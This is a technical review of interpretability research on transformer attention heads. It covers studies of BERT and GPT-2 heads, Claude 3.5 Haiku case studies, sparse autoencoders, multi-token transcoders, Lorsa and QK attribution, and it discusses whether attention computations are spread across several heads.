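The oldest way to study a head in a trained language model is to run text through the model and look at what the head attends to and what it outputs. In the toy models, two heads that seem to track odd and even positions may actually be updating two unrelated factors, so these observations need careful interpretation. Still, many heads in language models have recognizable patterns, which are the main reason researchers began studying heads one at a time.

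### Heads that match grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words and can attend to both earlier and later ones. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no training, taking the other word it attends to most as its prediction for a given word. They compared these predictions with the grammatical relations that linguists had marked in Wall Street Journal text. Their baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

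| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to the word it modifies | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The direct-object head clearly does more than attend to the word a fixed distance away, but the best head for noun pairs like "stock market" does not. Another head linked a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

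No single head did well at grammar as a whole, and Clark and colleagues concluded that BERT's knowledge of syntax is distributed across heads. A probe that combined all the attention maps, using word vectors, found the right parent word 77% of the time. This is a weaker kind of distribution than the one at issue here, because different heads cover different relations and the result doesn't show that several heads work together on any one relation.

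The same study found an early sign that attention weights can be misleading. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to a marker that separates passages of text. In the direct-object head, words that were not nouns mostly attended to this marker. Changing how much attention the marker received barely affected BERT's predictions, so the researchers suspected that heads attend to it when their function does not apply.

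An attention weight does not show what the head copies, so in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, Jo and Myaeng (2020) trained probes on the heads' output vectors, using ten tasks and seven models. When the task was to identify whether the subject was singular or plural, only a few heads in BERT gave good accuracy, but many did in the GPT models. Detecting that someone has replaced a noun or verb in the sentence depends more on meaning, and the better heads for this task were mostly from the middle layers upward.

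They also joined the outputs of BERT's 12 best heads for each task, taken from any layer, into a vector as wide as the residual stream. A probe on this vector detected replaced words with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best single layer. In identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 73.1%. The information was therefore easier to read from a selection of heads than from any one layer. But the researchers chose and joined the heads, and BERT itself may never combine their outputs.

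### An attention pattern with a simpler explanation

Working out a word's meaning from context is a small case of semantic integration. For example, "lamb" is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from such a noun to the word that settles its meaning, using Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

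In the smaller model, one head in layer 3 mostly attended to the previous token. It looked like a disambiguation head because, in the original sentences, that token was the adjective that decided the meaning. The head put 0.76 of its attention on the adjective, on average, and this share rose during training along with the model's ability to separate the meanings. When the researchers inserted a phrase after the adjective, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of".

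A neighbouring head still attended to the adjective across the inserted phrase, but neither head worked reliably when a verb or another noun determined the meaning, as in "he swung the bat". The larger model had heads that passed all of these tests, including some in layers 1, 4 and 6. It is still unclear whether these heads respond specifically to ambiguity, since they might attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork".

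Rivière and Trott also set the query and key matrices of these heads to zero, which makes a head spread its attention evenly. They measured disambiguation by how well distances between the model's vectors for a word explained people's ratings of how related its meanings were. In the small model, disabling the two heads lowered this score by about a fifth, beyond the drop from disabling control heads. In the larger model, the extra drop was about 0.001 on a score of 0.52 when averaged over layers, and there was none in the best layer. The heads with the most convincing patterns therefore had almost no measurable effect, perhaps because other heads among the 384 do similar work. A head that mostly attends to the previous word did help the small model, because English adjectives usually come just before their nouns.

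### Giving heads a topic

More recent studies label heads by their outputs. In its last step, a language model compares its final vector with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) use these directions as a dictionary in *Head Pursuit*. They collect a head's outputs over many prompts and pick the token direction that best matches all of them. They then fit the outputs with that direction, subtract the fit, and search the remainder for the next direction.

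On trivia questions, one head of Mistral-7B gave "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another gave "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". A third, which the researchers label "Politics", gave "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton".

The method finds heads for a chosen topic by keeping only the relevant tokens in the dictionary and ranking heads by how much of their output these tokens explain. Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the outputs of the top eight heads for country names, 0.8% of the total. Performance fell noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and more gradually on others. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. When heads were instead ranked by the average score they gave to country names, a simpler method, reversing the top heads reduced performance equally on both kinds of question.

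These results support a role for the eight heads as a group. They don't show that any of the heads deals only with countries, because the prompts were all trivia questions and the dictionary contained only country names. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) makes a similar but broader claim, assigning eight functions, including semantic understanding and logical reasoning, to small sets of heads. It tests this by masking those heads and comparing the effect with that of masking random heads. Even if a small set matters for a task, its heads could still work jointly, so such a result is compatible with distributed computation.

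Teimouri, Kanerva and Ginter (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Multi-Head Attention and Multi-Aspect Embedding*, show that a topic can be linked to part of a model's final vector rather than to a head. They studied a model that turns documents into vectors and compared how its 32 heads responded to documents on different topics. They saw "no clear signal" in the heads' outputs. But when they cut the final vector into 32 slices, they found that slice 10 responded only to politics and conflict.

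The researchers present this as evidence of specialized heads, although they acknowledge that the slices may not correspond to heads. Such a correspondence is unlikely because each head's output matrix can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so a slice of the stream contains output from all the heads and the feed-forward layers. The result is better evidence that the final vector contains topic information than that individual heads specialize in topics.

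### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A head can look specialized because a researcher tested it on only one kind of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for viewing heads over a broad sample of text, and applies it to four heads of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool shows a head's attention patterns and the clusters among its queries, keys and outputs. It can also break down an attention score into contributions from pairs of features (QK attribution), and the head's output in a similar way (OV attribution).

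**Fuzzy induction.** In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Because "gleam" had not occurred before, the pattern alone ruled out ordinary induction, which matches exact tokens. The pattern suggested rhyme but did not establish what the head was matching.

In QK attribution, the head loosely matched a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In OV attribution, it copied literally, reading a line break and promoting a line break. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or words across languages. Literal matching was common in early layers, and looser matching in middle ones. This pattern fits the content sense of "high-level" better than the depth sense.

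One early-layer head does three jobs. Earlier work on how the model breaks lines found that the head helps compute the width of a line. Its attention patterns on ordinary text showed two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

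Different tokens can produce similar activations, so what look like three behaviours in the text might be one operation inside the head. The researchers checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. Together with the attention patterns, this is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, although the researchers treat the clusters only as a guide. A direct test would split the head into three parts and check that together they reproduce the original head.

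Even here, neither the attention patterns nor the attributions showed the full rule the head follows. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 the same way.

A middle-layer head known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions had no such questions among its strongest examples. Its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its function, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Attribution was more useful, and suggested that in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the head matches "about to produce this content" with "this content is relevant" and then copies the matching content.

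The features involved were different in each case, so the answer-selection head could have one general behaviour or many that look alike. To find out which, the researchers examined how the head's key weights transform features. Several features that mean roughly "this is the relevant content" are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. By contrast, after the line-width head's key weights were applied, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. The researchers' "best guess" is that the answer-selection head does one thing, but they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

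**Suppression within a set.** The fourth head attends between places, people and teams. Its patterns showed little else, and some were unexpected. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. The researchers then wrote their own sentences and noticed that the head attended to the item that did not belong. For example, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

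They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with 20% expected by chance. The head's query and key weights explain this because they reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, that similarity is +0.17, but after the researchers subtracted averages, the country's query and its cities' keys had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47. For cities elsewhere, the figure was +0.01.

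The results were messier on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "a real laugh". Using attribution, the researchers found a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median was 0.27.

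An attention map of this head would show a meaningless link between "Ivory" and "a", but the actual comparison is between two countries and takes two heads in different layers. Luger and colleagues think suppression is only part of what the head does with places, since many of its examples do not clearly fit. They picked these four heads as case studies, and included the line-width head because its behaviours separated so cleanly. We therefore can't infer from them how many heads in the model would be equally easy to interpret.

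### How much of a head depends on context

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to survey every head without choosing a task. They ask how well someone could predict a head's output if they knew only the tokens in the text and how the head treats those tokens on average.

Let $\bar{A}_{st}$ be the average attention that token $s$ pays to token $t$ in texts where $t$ occurs, and $\mu_t$ the average of what the head copies from $t$. For a particular text $X$, the predicted attention $\hat{A}_t$ and predicted output $\hat{z}$ are

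$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{\bar{A}_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X}\bar{A}_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_{t \in X}\hat{A}_t\,\mu_t$$

Suppose "good" pays an average of 0.1 to "was", 0.6 to "not" and 0.1 to itself. In "was not good", these are divided by their total of 0.8, which gives predictions of 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125. The order of the words makes no difference. If the head actually pays attention $A_t$ and copies $v_t$, the error is

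$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\,v_t + \sum_t \hat{A}_t\,(v_t - \mu_t)$$

The first sum is large when the head attends somewhere unusual, and the second is large when the tokens it attends to carry information they do not normally carry, such as the Zambian features at "a".

Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how much their actual outputs deviated from predicted ones. For every common token, they averaged each head's actual outputs and its predicted outputs, then compared the directions of the two averages. The 20 heads with the largest deviations include three induction heads and five heads that move names in the Mary-and-John task. The induction heads' deviations come more from where they attend, while the name movers' come more from the information in the tokens they attend to.

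Dependence on context is a broad category, though. Five of the top seven heads move information about absolute position, which has little to do with meaning. Four others seem to move content. For one of them, L9H8, the eight largest deviations all decoded to the topic of the document, which suggests a role in integration, but that is only eight examples. Three heads in the top 20 have no confident description.

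Heads that attend to copies of the current token and heads that attend to the previous token score lowest. The previous-token heads score low even though token identity predicts their attention badly in any single sentence. Such a head puts nearly all its weight on one neighbour, while the prediction spreads the weight over the whole text. Over many texts these errors average out, and what remains is the pattern of which tokens tend to follow which. A low score therefore means that a head's average behaviour is predictable, though the head may still use its context.

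Low-ranked heads can also be necessary for a contextual computation. Previous-token heads near the bottom of the ranking supply information that induction heads near the top use, and duplicate-token heads do the same for name-mover heads. Adler and colleagues suggest that the early heads apply one rule everywhere and the later heads look up the result when it is relevant to the context. If so, keeping only the top-ranked heads would remove the first part of a distributed computation.

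### The hypernymy study and its post-mortem

One research group in Hamburg has made the main objection to attention maps partly by criticizing a method it had used itself. Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, asked whether BERT's attention reflects hypernymy, the relation between a word and a broader category, such as "raven" and "bird". They wrote five sentence patterns and filled each with three kinds of noun pair:

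- a true category, as in "I like ravens and other animals"
- a wrong category, as in "I like ravens and other people"
- a related word at the same level, as in "I like ravens and other crows"

Each set had 3,425 examples. For every sentence, the researchers recorded the attention between the two nouns in all 144 heads and trained a classifier on these 144 numbers. It identified the correct set 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and distinguished any two sets with 84% to 88% accuracy. "Raven" and "crow" are similar in meaning, so the researchers concluded that the attention reflects more than similarity.

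Regneri and colleagues acknowledged that the classifier might partly distinguish sensible sentences from absurd ones. It may also be recognizing particular words, since "animal" and "bird" fit many of the true pairs, while the other sets fill the same slot with different nouns. Testing it on category words absent from the training data would help settle this. The design also can't show that BERT uses these differences.

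Three members of the group returned to the question with a colleague in *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026). They tried to explain models through attention, and separately through properties predicted from word vectors, and both attempts failed. Reading an attention map as a relation between words assumes that each position still stands for its original word in later layers, but they found that the similarity between a position's vector and its original word vector had dropped substantially by the middle layers. When they shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, the resulting maps still looked linguistic.

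Heads that attend by position are one likely reason attention maps can still resemble grammar after the word vectors are shuffled. Four of BERT's heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and such heads will still link neighbouring words if the position information stays in place. These links will often match grammatical ones. In Clark and colleagues' data, picking the word after a determiner finds its noun 52% of the time.

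This is a serious problem for anyone who interprets maps by eye, but less so for the direct-object result, which beat the positional baseline by 47 percentage points. The post-mortem also reports no numbers for its attention tests, only the visual judgement that the maps "looked linguistic". A more informative test would have been to run the 2024 classifier on the shuffled inputs. If its accuracy had stayed near 75%, the hypernymy result would have been discredited.

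Similarity can drop even when the word vector remains intact, so the drop is limited evidence that the word has been lost. For example, if a word vector has length 1 and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 3, the cosine similarity with the original falls to 0.32, but the word vector is still fully present and a head could read it. The drop does show that the position now holds much more than the word. The link from "Ivory" to "a" is a clear case, where the word at the attended position was irrelevant.

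Abdelhalim and colleagues tested only attention maps, so their results do not directly undermine methods that inspect head outputs. Elhelo and Geva (2024) used such a method to study hypernymy in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They passed each word's vector through a head's OV circuit and checked which vocabulary tokens the result promoted. A head scores well on hypernymy if it tends to promote the category when given the object.

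The calculation relies on the assumption criticized in the post-mortem, because it feeds the head an original word vector instead of whatever the position holds by that layer. Elhelo and Geva checked the assumption by running Llama-3.1-8B on short prompts and recording its heads' outputs. Across heads, the predicted and observed scores correlated at 0.73 for hypernymy but only 0.36 for giving the last letter of a word.

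They then removed the heads with the highest hypernymy scores. Accuracy at naming an object's category fell from 0.78 to 0.39, while removing random heads lowered it only to 0.68. Accuracy on other tasks fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. This is stronger evidence that heads take part in hypernymy than the attention classifier provides, but it tests whether the model can recall a category from one word, not how it relates two nouns in a sentence.

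Methods that interpret a head's output as a list of words it promotes can also miss what the head does, because the output may serve as input to a later head rather than directly affect the next-word prediction. In the five GPT-2 heads that move positional information, 90% to 99% of the variation in output for a given token lies in the part of the residual stream that encodes position, so a list of promoted words would reveal almost nothing about what these heads do.

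## Learning new units from attention activations

If the head is the wrong unit for studying attention, researchers can train a second network to find better units. They collect attention activations from many texts, and the network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then study these entries instead of the heads.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

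The simplest network of this kind is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up one learned direction for each active feature. Training minimizes reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the total activation, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied SAEs to attention layers in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Instead of training one SAE per head, they laid the heads' weighted sums of values side by side, before the output matrix, and trained a single SAE on the long vector:

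$$\left[r^{1}, \ldots, r^{H}\right] \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. Each direction has one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. Head $h$ gets the share

$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{h}\rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_i^{h'}\rVert}$$

If the slices for two heads have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the two heads' shares of the feature are 57% and 43%. An SAE trained on one head at a time could not find a feature spread across two heads.

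In GPT-2 small, the SAEs used between 3 and 21 active features per token on average, depending on the layer. Deleting a layer's attention output makes the model's predictions worse, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction undid 76% to 99% of that damage. The researchers inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them. One type of feature fires on "black" and predicts "board" if "blackboard" occurred earlier. Others indicate that the current sentence is a question or that the text is about pets. Heads in layers 4 to 9 had the most abstract features, while those in the last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments and completed word pairs, so abstract content again peaked before the end of the network.

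Kissane and colleagues also used the features to form hypotheses that they could test without the SAE. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two seemingly redundant induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and the features suggested that 5.1 needs a longer match with the earlier text. On random repeated tokens, 5.1's attention to the token that induction predicts rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the match grew from one token to two or more, whereas 5.5's already reached 0.7 with one. On real text, shortening the match to one token cut 5.1's attention from 0.55 to 0.05 but left 5.5's at 0.43.

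The second case was the Mary-and-John task, in which earlier heads send later ones a signal about the position of the repeated name. The SAE features suggested that this signal records whether the name first appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues took the induction layers' outputs from prompts that had new names and added filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching in these outputs preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching in outputs from a prompt changed only by replacing "and" with "alongside" preserved 43%.

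The SAEs were useful here, but a feature with slices in several heads is weaker evidence of distributed computation than it seems. Suppose two heads respond to different cues that nearly always occur together, and each writes with a strength of 1 in its own slice. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2, while one merged feature would have an activation of 1.41, the length of the combined vector. The SAE's penalty on total activation therefore favours merging them, even if the rest of the model uses the two outputs separately. An SAE can also split a single operation into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token is next by induction", although an induction head may be doing the same copying operation for all of them.

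The heads that contribute to each of these features can also change from one prompt to the next. The features describe what arrives at a token but don't give a stable rule for where it comes from.

### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues addressed this with the multi-token transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same vector. The multi-token version does this for a whole text. An encoder computes feature activations at each source token. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's real heads, which carries its activation to later tokens. A decoder then writes the feature's direction at the destination.

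If $\ell_k^h$ is the weight that feature $k$ gives to head $h$, the predicted output at position $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \left(\sum_j \sum_h \ell_k^h A_{ij}^h\, f_k(x_j)\right) d_k$$

A feature's weights on the attention heads form its head-loading vector. Suppose a negation feature has an activation of 2 at "not" and a weight of 0.5 on each of two heads. If these heads attend from "good" to "not" with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the feature's attention is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and it reaches "good" with a strength of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Anthropic's toy model of five units in two heads has the same form.

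The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns at both ends. One attended to surprising items, such as a 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, writing a positive value before the reversal and a negative value after it. This unit seems involved in semantic integration, although the notes include no intervention on it. Features for induction relied mainly on the known induction heads, and several often had almost the same head loadings.

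Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether a single unit should capture both where information moves and what information moves. They trained an encoder as an ordinary SAE, which ignores attention, and then learned only how to move its features through single heads. The resulting features were harder to interpret than those of single-head transcoders trained normally, and they reconstructed the output about as well or worse, except when very few features were active. This supports defining an attention unit by both where it moves information and what it moves, as the attention superposition hypothesis does.

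### What limiting each feature to one head can show

The most important experiment used a second version of the transcoder in which every feature could use only one head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also linked apparently unrelated tokens much more often. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" toward attention superposition.

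The restricted and free versions both trade error against sparsity, so a general preference for few features doesn't explain the gap between them. Ordinary polysemanticity doesn't explain it either. If each head contributed to several units but each unit used only one head, the restricted version could give each unit its own feature and do as well as the free one.

However, the restriction applies only to a feature's attention pattern. The decoder is still free, so a feature that uses the pattern of head 1 can write everything that heads 1, 2 and 3 write together, as long as all three attend in the same way. The comparison should therefore come out as follows:

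| Arrangement in the model | Is one head's pattern enough? | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit uses one head, and heads may serve several units | yes | none |
| Heads with the same pattern divide one OV circuit | yes | none |
| Heads with different patterns copy the same information | no | yes |
| More units than heads, each unit a mix of patterns | no | yes |

In the second row, the computation is distributed, but the experiment would not detect it. The third row corresponds to GPT-2's heads 5.1 and 5.5. If both heads copy "Potter" but have different patterns, one free feature can use the sum of the two patterns, while the restricted version needs two features. Two overlapping heads can therefore produce a twofold gap without superposition.

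The result is good evidence that many features need more than one head's attention pattern, but it doesn't show whether the cause is superposition or overlap between similar heads. Training may also contribute to the gap, because a feature that settles on the wrong head early may have trouble switching to another. Researchers could measure that contribution by training both versions on a small transformer in which every unit is known to use one head.

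Superposition in the strict sense also requires more units than heads, but the dictionary doesn't establish how many units there are, because the number 100,000 was a design choice. If several induction features with the same head loadings are really one unit that copies many kinds of content, the true number is smaller. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by their head loadings, expecting small groups for skip-trigrams and large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, regardless of how many groups they specified. The data showed no clear boundaries between units, the same difficulty that made Anthropic reconsider its count of skip-trigrams in the toy model.

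### Evidence of sharing between layers

A multi-token transcoder covers one layer, but a distributed computation can span several. To look for computations that span layers, the same team trained SAEs on value vectors, which hold the information each head would copy from a token. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. One SAE covered both layers, and two others covered one layer each. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the other two combined.

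Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. But the result could also come from features that persist in the residual stream. A feature such as "this token is a surname" may still be there six layers later, so the value vectors of both layers will contain it. It then counts as two active features in the separate SAEs but only one in the joint SAE. If every active feature persisted, the joint SAE would need exactly half as many active features as the separate SAEs combined. The result therefore supports shared content more than joint computation, particularly since value vectors contain no information about where heads attend.

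### Lorsa

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) learns its own attention patterns, whereas multi-token transcoders take theirs from the original heads. He et al. replace a whole attention layer with thousands of narrow heads and train them to reproduce the layer's output from the same input, as Anthropic had tried to do with its replacement layer.

Each Lorsa head reads a single number from every token and writes along a single direction. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, a guide from the research group that developed the method, gives the computation for head $i$ as

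$$\tilde{z}^{\,i} = A^{h(i)}\, x\, w_v^{i}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i z^{i}\, w_o^{i}$$

The vector $w_v^i$ determines what the head reads, and $w_o^i$ determines where it writes. The head shares its learned attention pattern $A^{h(i)}$ with other heads. At each token, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute, so $z^i$ equals $\tilde{z}^{\,i}$ for those heads and zero for the rest.

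| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

To compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, He and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write an explanation of each from example texts and then predict its behaviour on other texts, with more accurate predictions scoring higher. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, each using 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features, Lorsa scored higher in six, the SAEs scored higher in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Lorsa heads are therefore about as interpretable as SAE features, and they also show which tokens the information came from. Explanations of both became less accurate in deeper layers.

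The learned heads often have narrow functions. In Pythia-160M, one performs induction for surnames, another for text in Italian, and a third responds to Apple products. Some heads in Llama-3.1-8B attend from all later tokens in a sentence to words about a single topic, such as the presidency. He et al. suggest that these heads keep the topic available as the model predicts later words, which would be a simple form of semantic integration.

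#### How many units extend over several heads

He and colleagues estimate in their main text that about a quarter of the units extend over several original heads, but their detailed count for Pythia-160M is higher. For each Lorsa head, they calculated how much of its output came from each original head and counted how many original heads it took to exceed 90%. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. The estimate of a quarter therefore matches only the units that need at least three.

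The cutoff also affects the count. A unit with 88% of its output from one head and 12% from another counts as spread over two, though it might reasonably be said to belong to the first. One Lorsa head is more clearly shared. It performs induction only for the word "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to it. A head can share particular cases of a behaviour and still dominate the behaviour overall. In a causal test of induction in general, 5.0 had by far the largest effect, at 4.00 compared with 0.62 for 5.7.

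Another result suggests that the original attention patterns are nearly sufficient. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to those of the original heads, 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output remained unexplained, compared with 11.2% when training could change the circuits. This may be consistent with the transcoder experiment, even though each Lorsa head with a fixed circuit also uses just one original head's pattern, because the two studies made different comparisons. Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of active features at equal error, while He and colleagues compared errors. If adding features reduces the error only slowly, a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features.

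#### Fetching a number in three pieces

When Llama-3.1-8B receives "36+62=", six Lorsa heads bring the two numbers to the final token. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. For the second number, the other three heads respond to numbers ending in 2, numbers from 55 to 99, and numbers from 38 to 63, which leaves only 62.

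Even after the replacement, it takes six components to identify one number. Each is easy to describe, but removing any one of them would leave the number ambiguous. Some of these heads also respond to different numbers depending on the operation. One responds to second numbers ending in 2 when the problem is addition, but only to 2 and 12 when it is multiplication. The GPT-4o scores measure how interpretable the components are, not whether each one matches a single computation.

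#### Shared circuits and unused heads

Lorsa's heads are not fully independent. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 shares a QK circuit, so a group resembles an ordinary head whose 64 value dimensions are active only occasionally. He and colleagues found that narrower QK circuits made the reconstruction much worse, and suggested that computing where to attend may require several dimensions. They also failed to find pairs of Lorsa heads in different layers that work together through queries or keys, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

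Most Lorsa heads were never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces part of this problem to initialization. Attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available space, and randomly initialized heads often point outside it. Initializing each group of Lorsa heads from the weights and output space of one original head sharply reduced the number of unused heads and improved the reconstruction. OpenMOSS now strongly recommends this method. It complicates tests of the distribution claim, however, because every group begins as a copy of one head, and a later count of units that stay within one head may partly reflect that starting point.

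The 2026 conference version by He and colleagues reports a new type of head that performs induction on characters inside tokens. It also describes a toy transformer in which learned sparse components replaced all the computation, giving clear circuits across the whole network. OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for the feed-forward layers in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the interpretability site Neuronpedia can now draw such circuits for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head in a circuit, the site lists the features that made the head attend where it did.

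### Why a head attends: QK attribution

That last step uses QK attribution, which explains an attention score instead of taking it as given. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to learn pairs of query and key features directly. When each side of a pair was a single direction, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more pairs did not improve it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from features that an SAE has already found in the residual stream. If the vectors at the query and key positions are sums of features, the attention score expands into one term for each pair:

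$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_a\sum_b f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a W_{QK}\, d_b^\top + \text{remaining terms}$$

The remaining terms contain the SAE's constant and its reconstruction error. Suppose the query position has an "opposite" feature with an activation of 2, the key position has an "adjective" feature with an activation of 3, and the weights give this pair 0.5 after the division. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. It adds nothing if either feature is absent.

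A second quantity, the head loading of a link, shows which heads carry information from one feature to another. For feature $s$ at position $j$ and feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\; f_s\, f_t\; d_s W^h_{OV}\, d_t^\top$$

Unlike a transcoder's head-loading vector, this is calculated for one link on one prompt. The method only links features in neighbouring layers because the number of possible routes grows too quickly across more layers. With 32 heads per layer, information could take about 39 million routes through five layers, since at each layer it can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream.

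#### Turning "small" into "large"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand", French for "large". Earlier work at Anthropic had found links from features for smallness to features for largeness, but not how the model got from one to the other. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of attention heads carries these links. Features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side help determine where these heads attend.

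The researchers tested this by steering, or strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model's output shifted from "grand" to "petit" itself and to synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* supports the OV half of this mechanism. It examined the OV circuits of models of various sizes and found heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". The QK attributions help explain when such heads act. Information from the surrounding sentence makes them attend to the adjective, and their OV circuits then change its meaning. The effect of *contraire* therefore depends on the word it applies to, which a fixed sum of word meanings cannot produce.

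This is some of the more direct evidence that attention itself can combine meanings, and that a group of heads does so together, but it comes from one prompt. Kamath and colleagues don't report how many heads are in the group, whether each head could combine the meanings alone, or whether the change happens late in the network.

#### Choosing and checking an answer

In another example, the model had to say when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A fairly small set of heads moved information about the letter B to the final position. In these heads' QK attributions, "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B interacted with the query's constant term, and more strongly with features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was due. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C.

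This explains how the model uses the information that 1945 is correct, but not how it combined "1945" with "end of World War II" to determine this. Reconstruction errors hid the inputs that came from other tokens at that step.

Kamath and colleagues explained more fully how Haiku answers a simpler question, whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group, called discordance heads, does so when they don't. Haiku does not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups shifted their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check "18+5=23", where their attention depended on whether the second number matched a query feature for numbers five apart.

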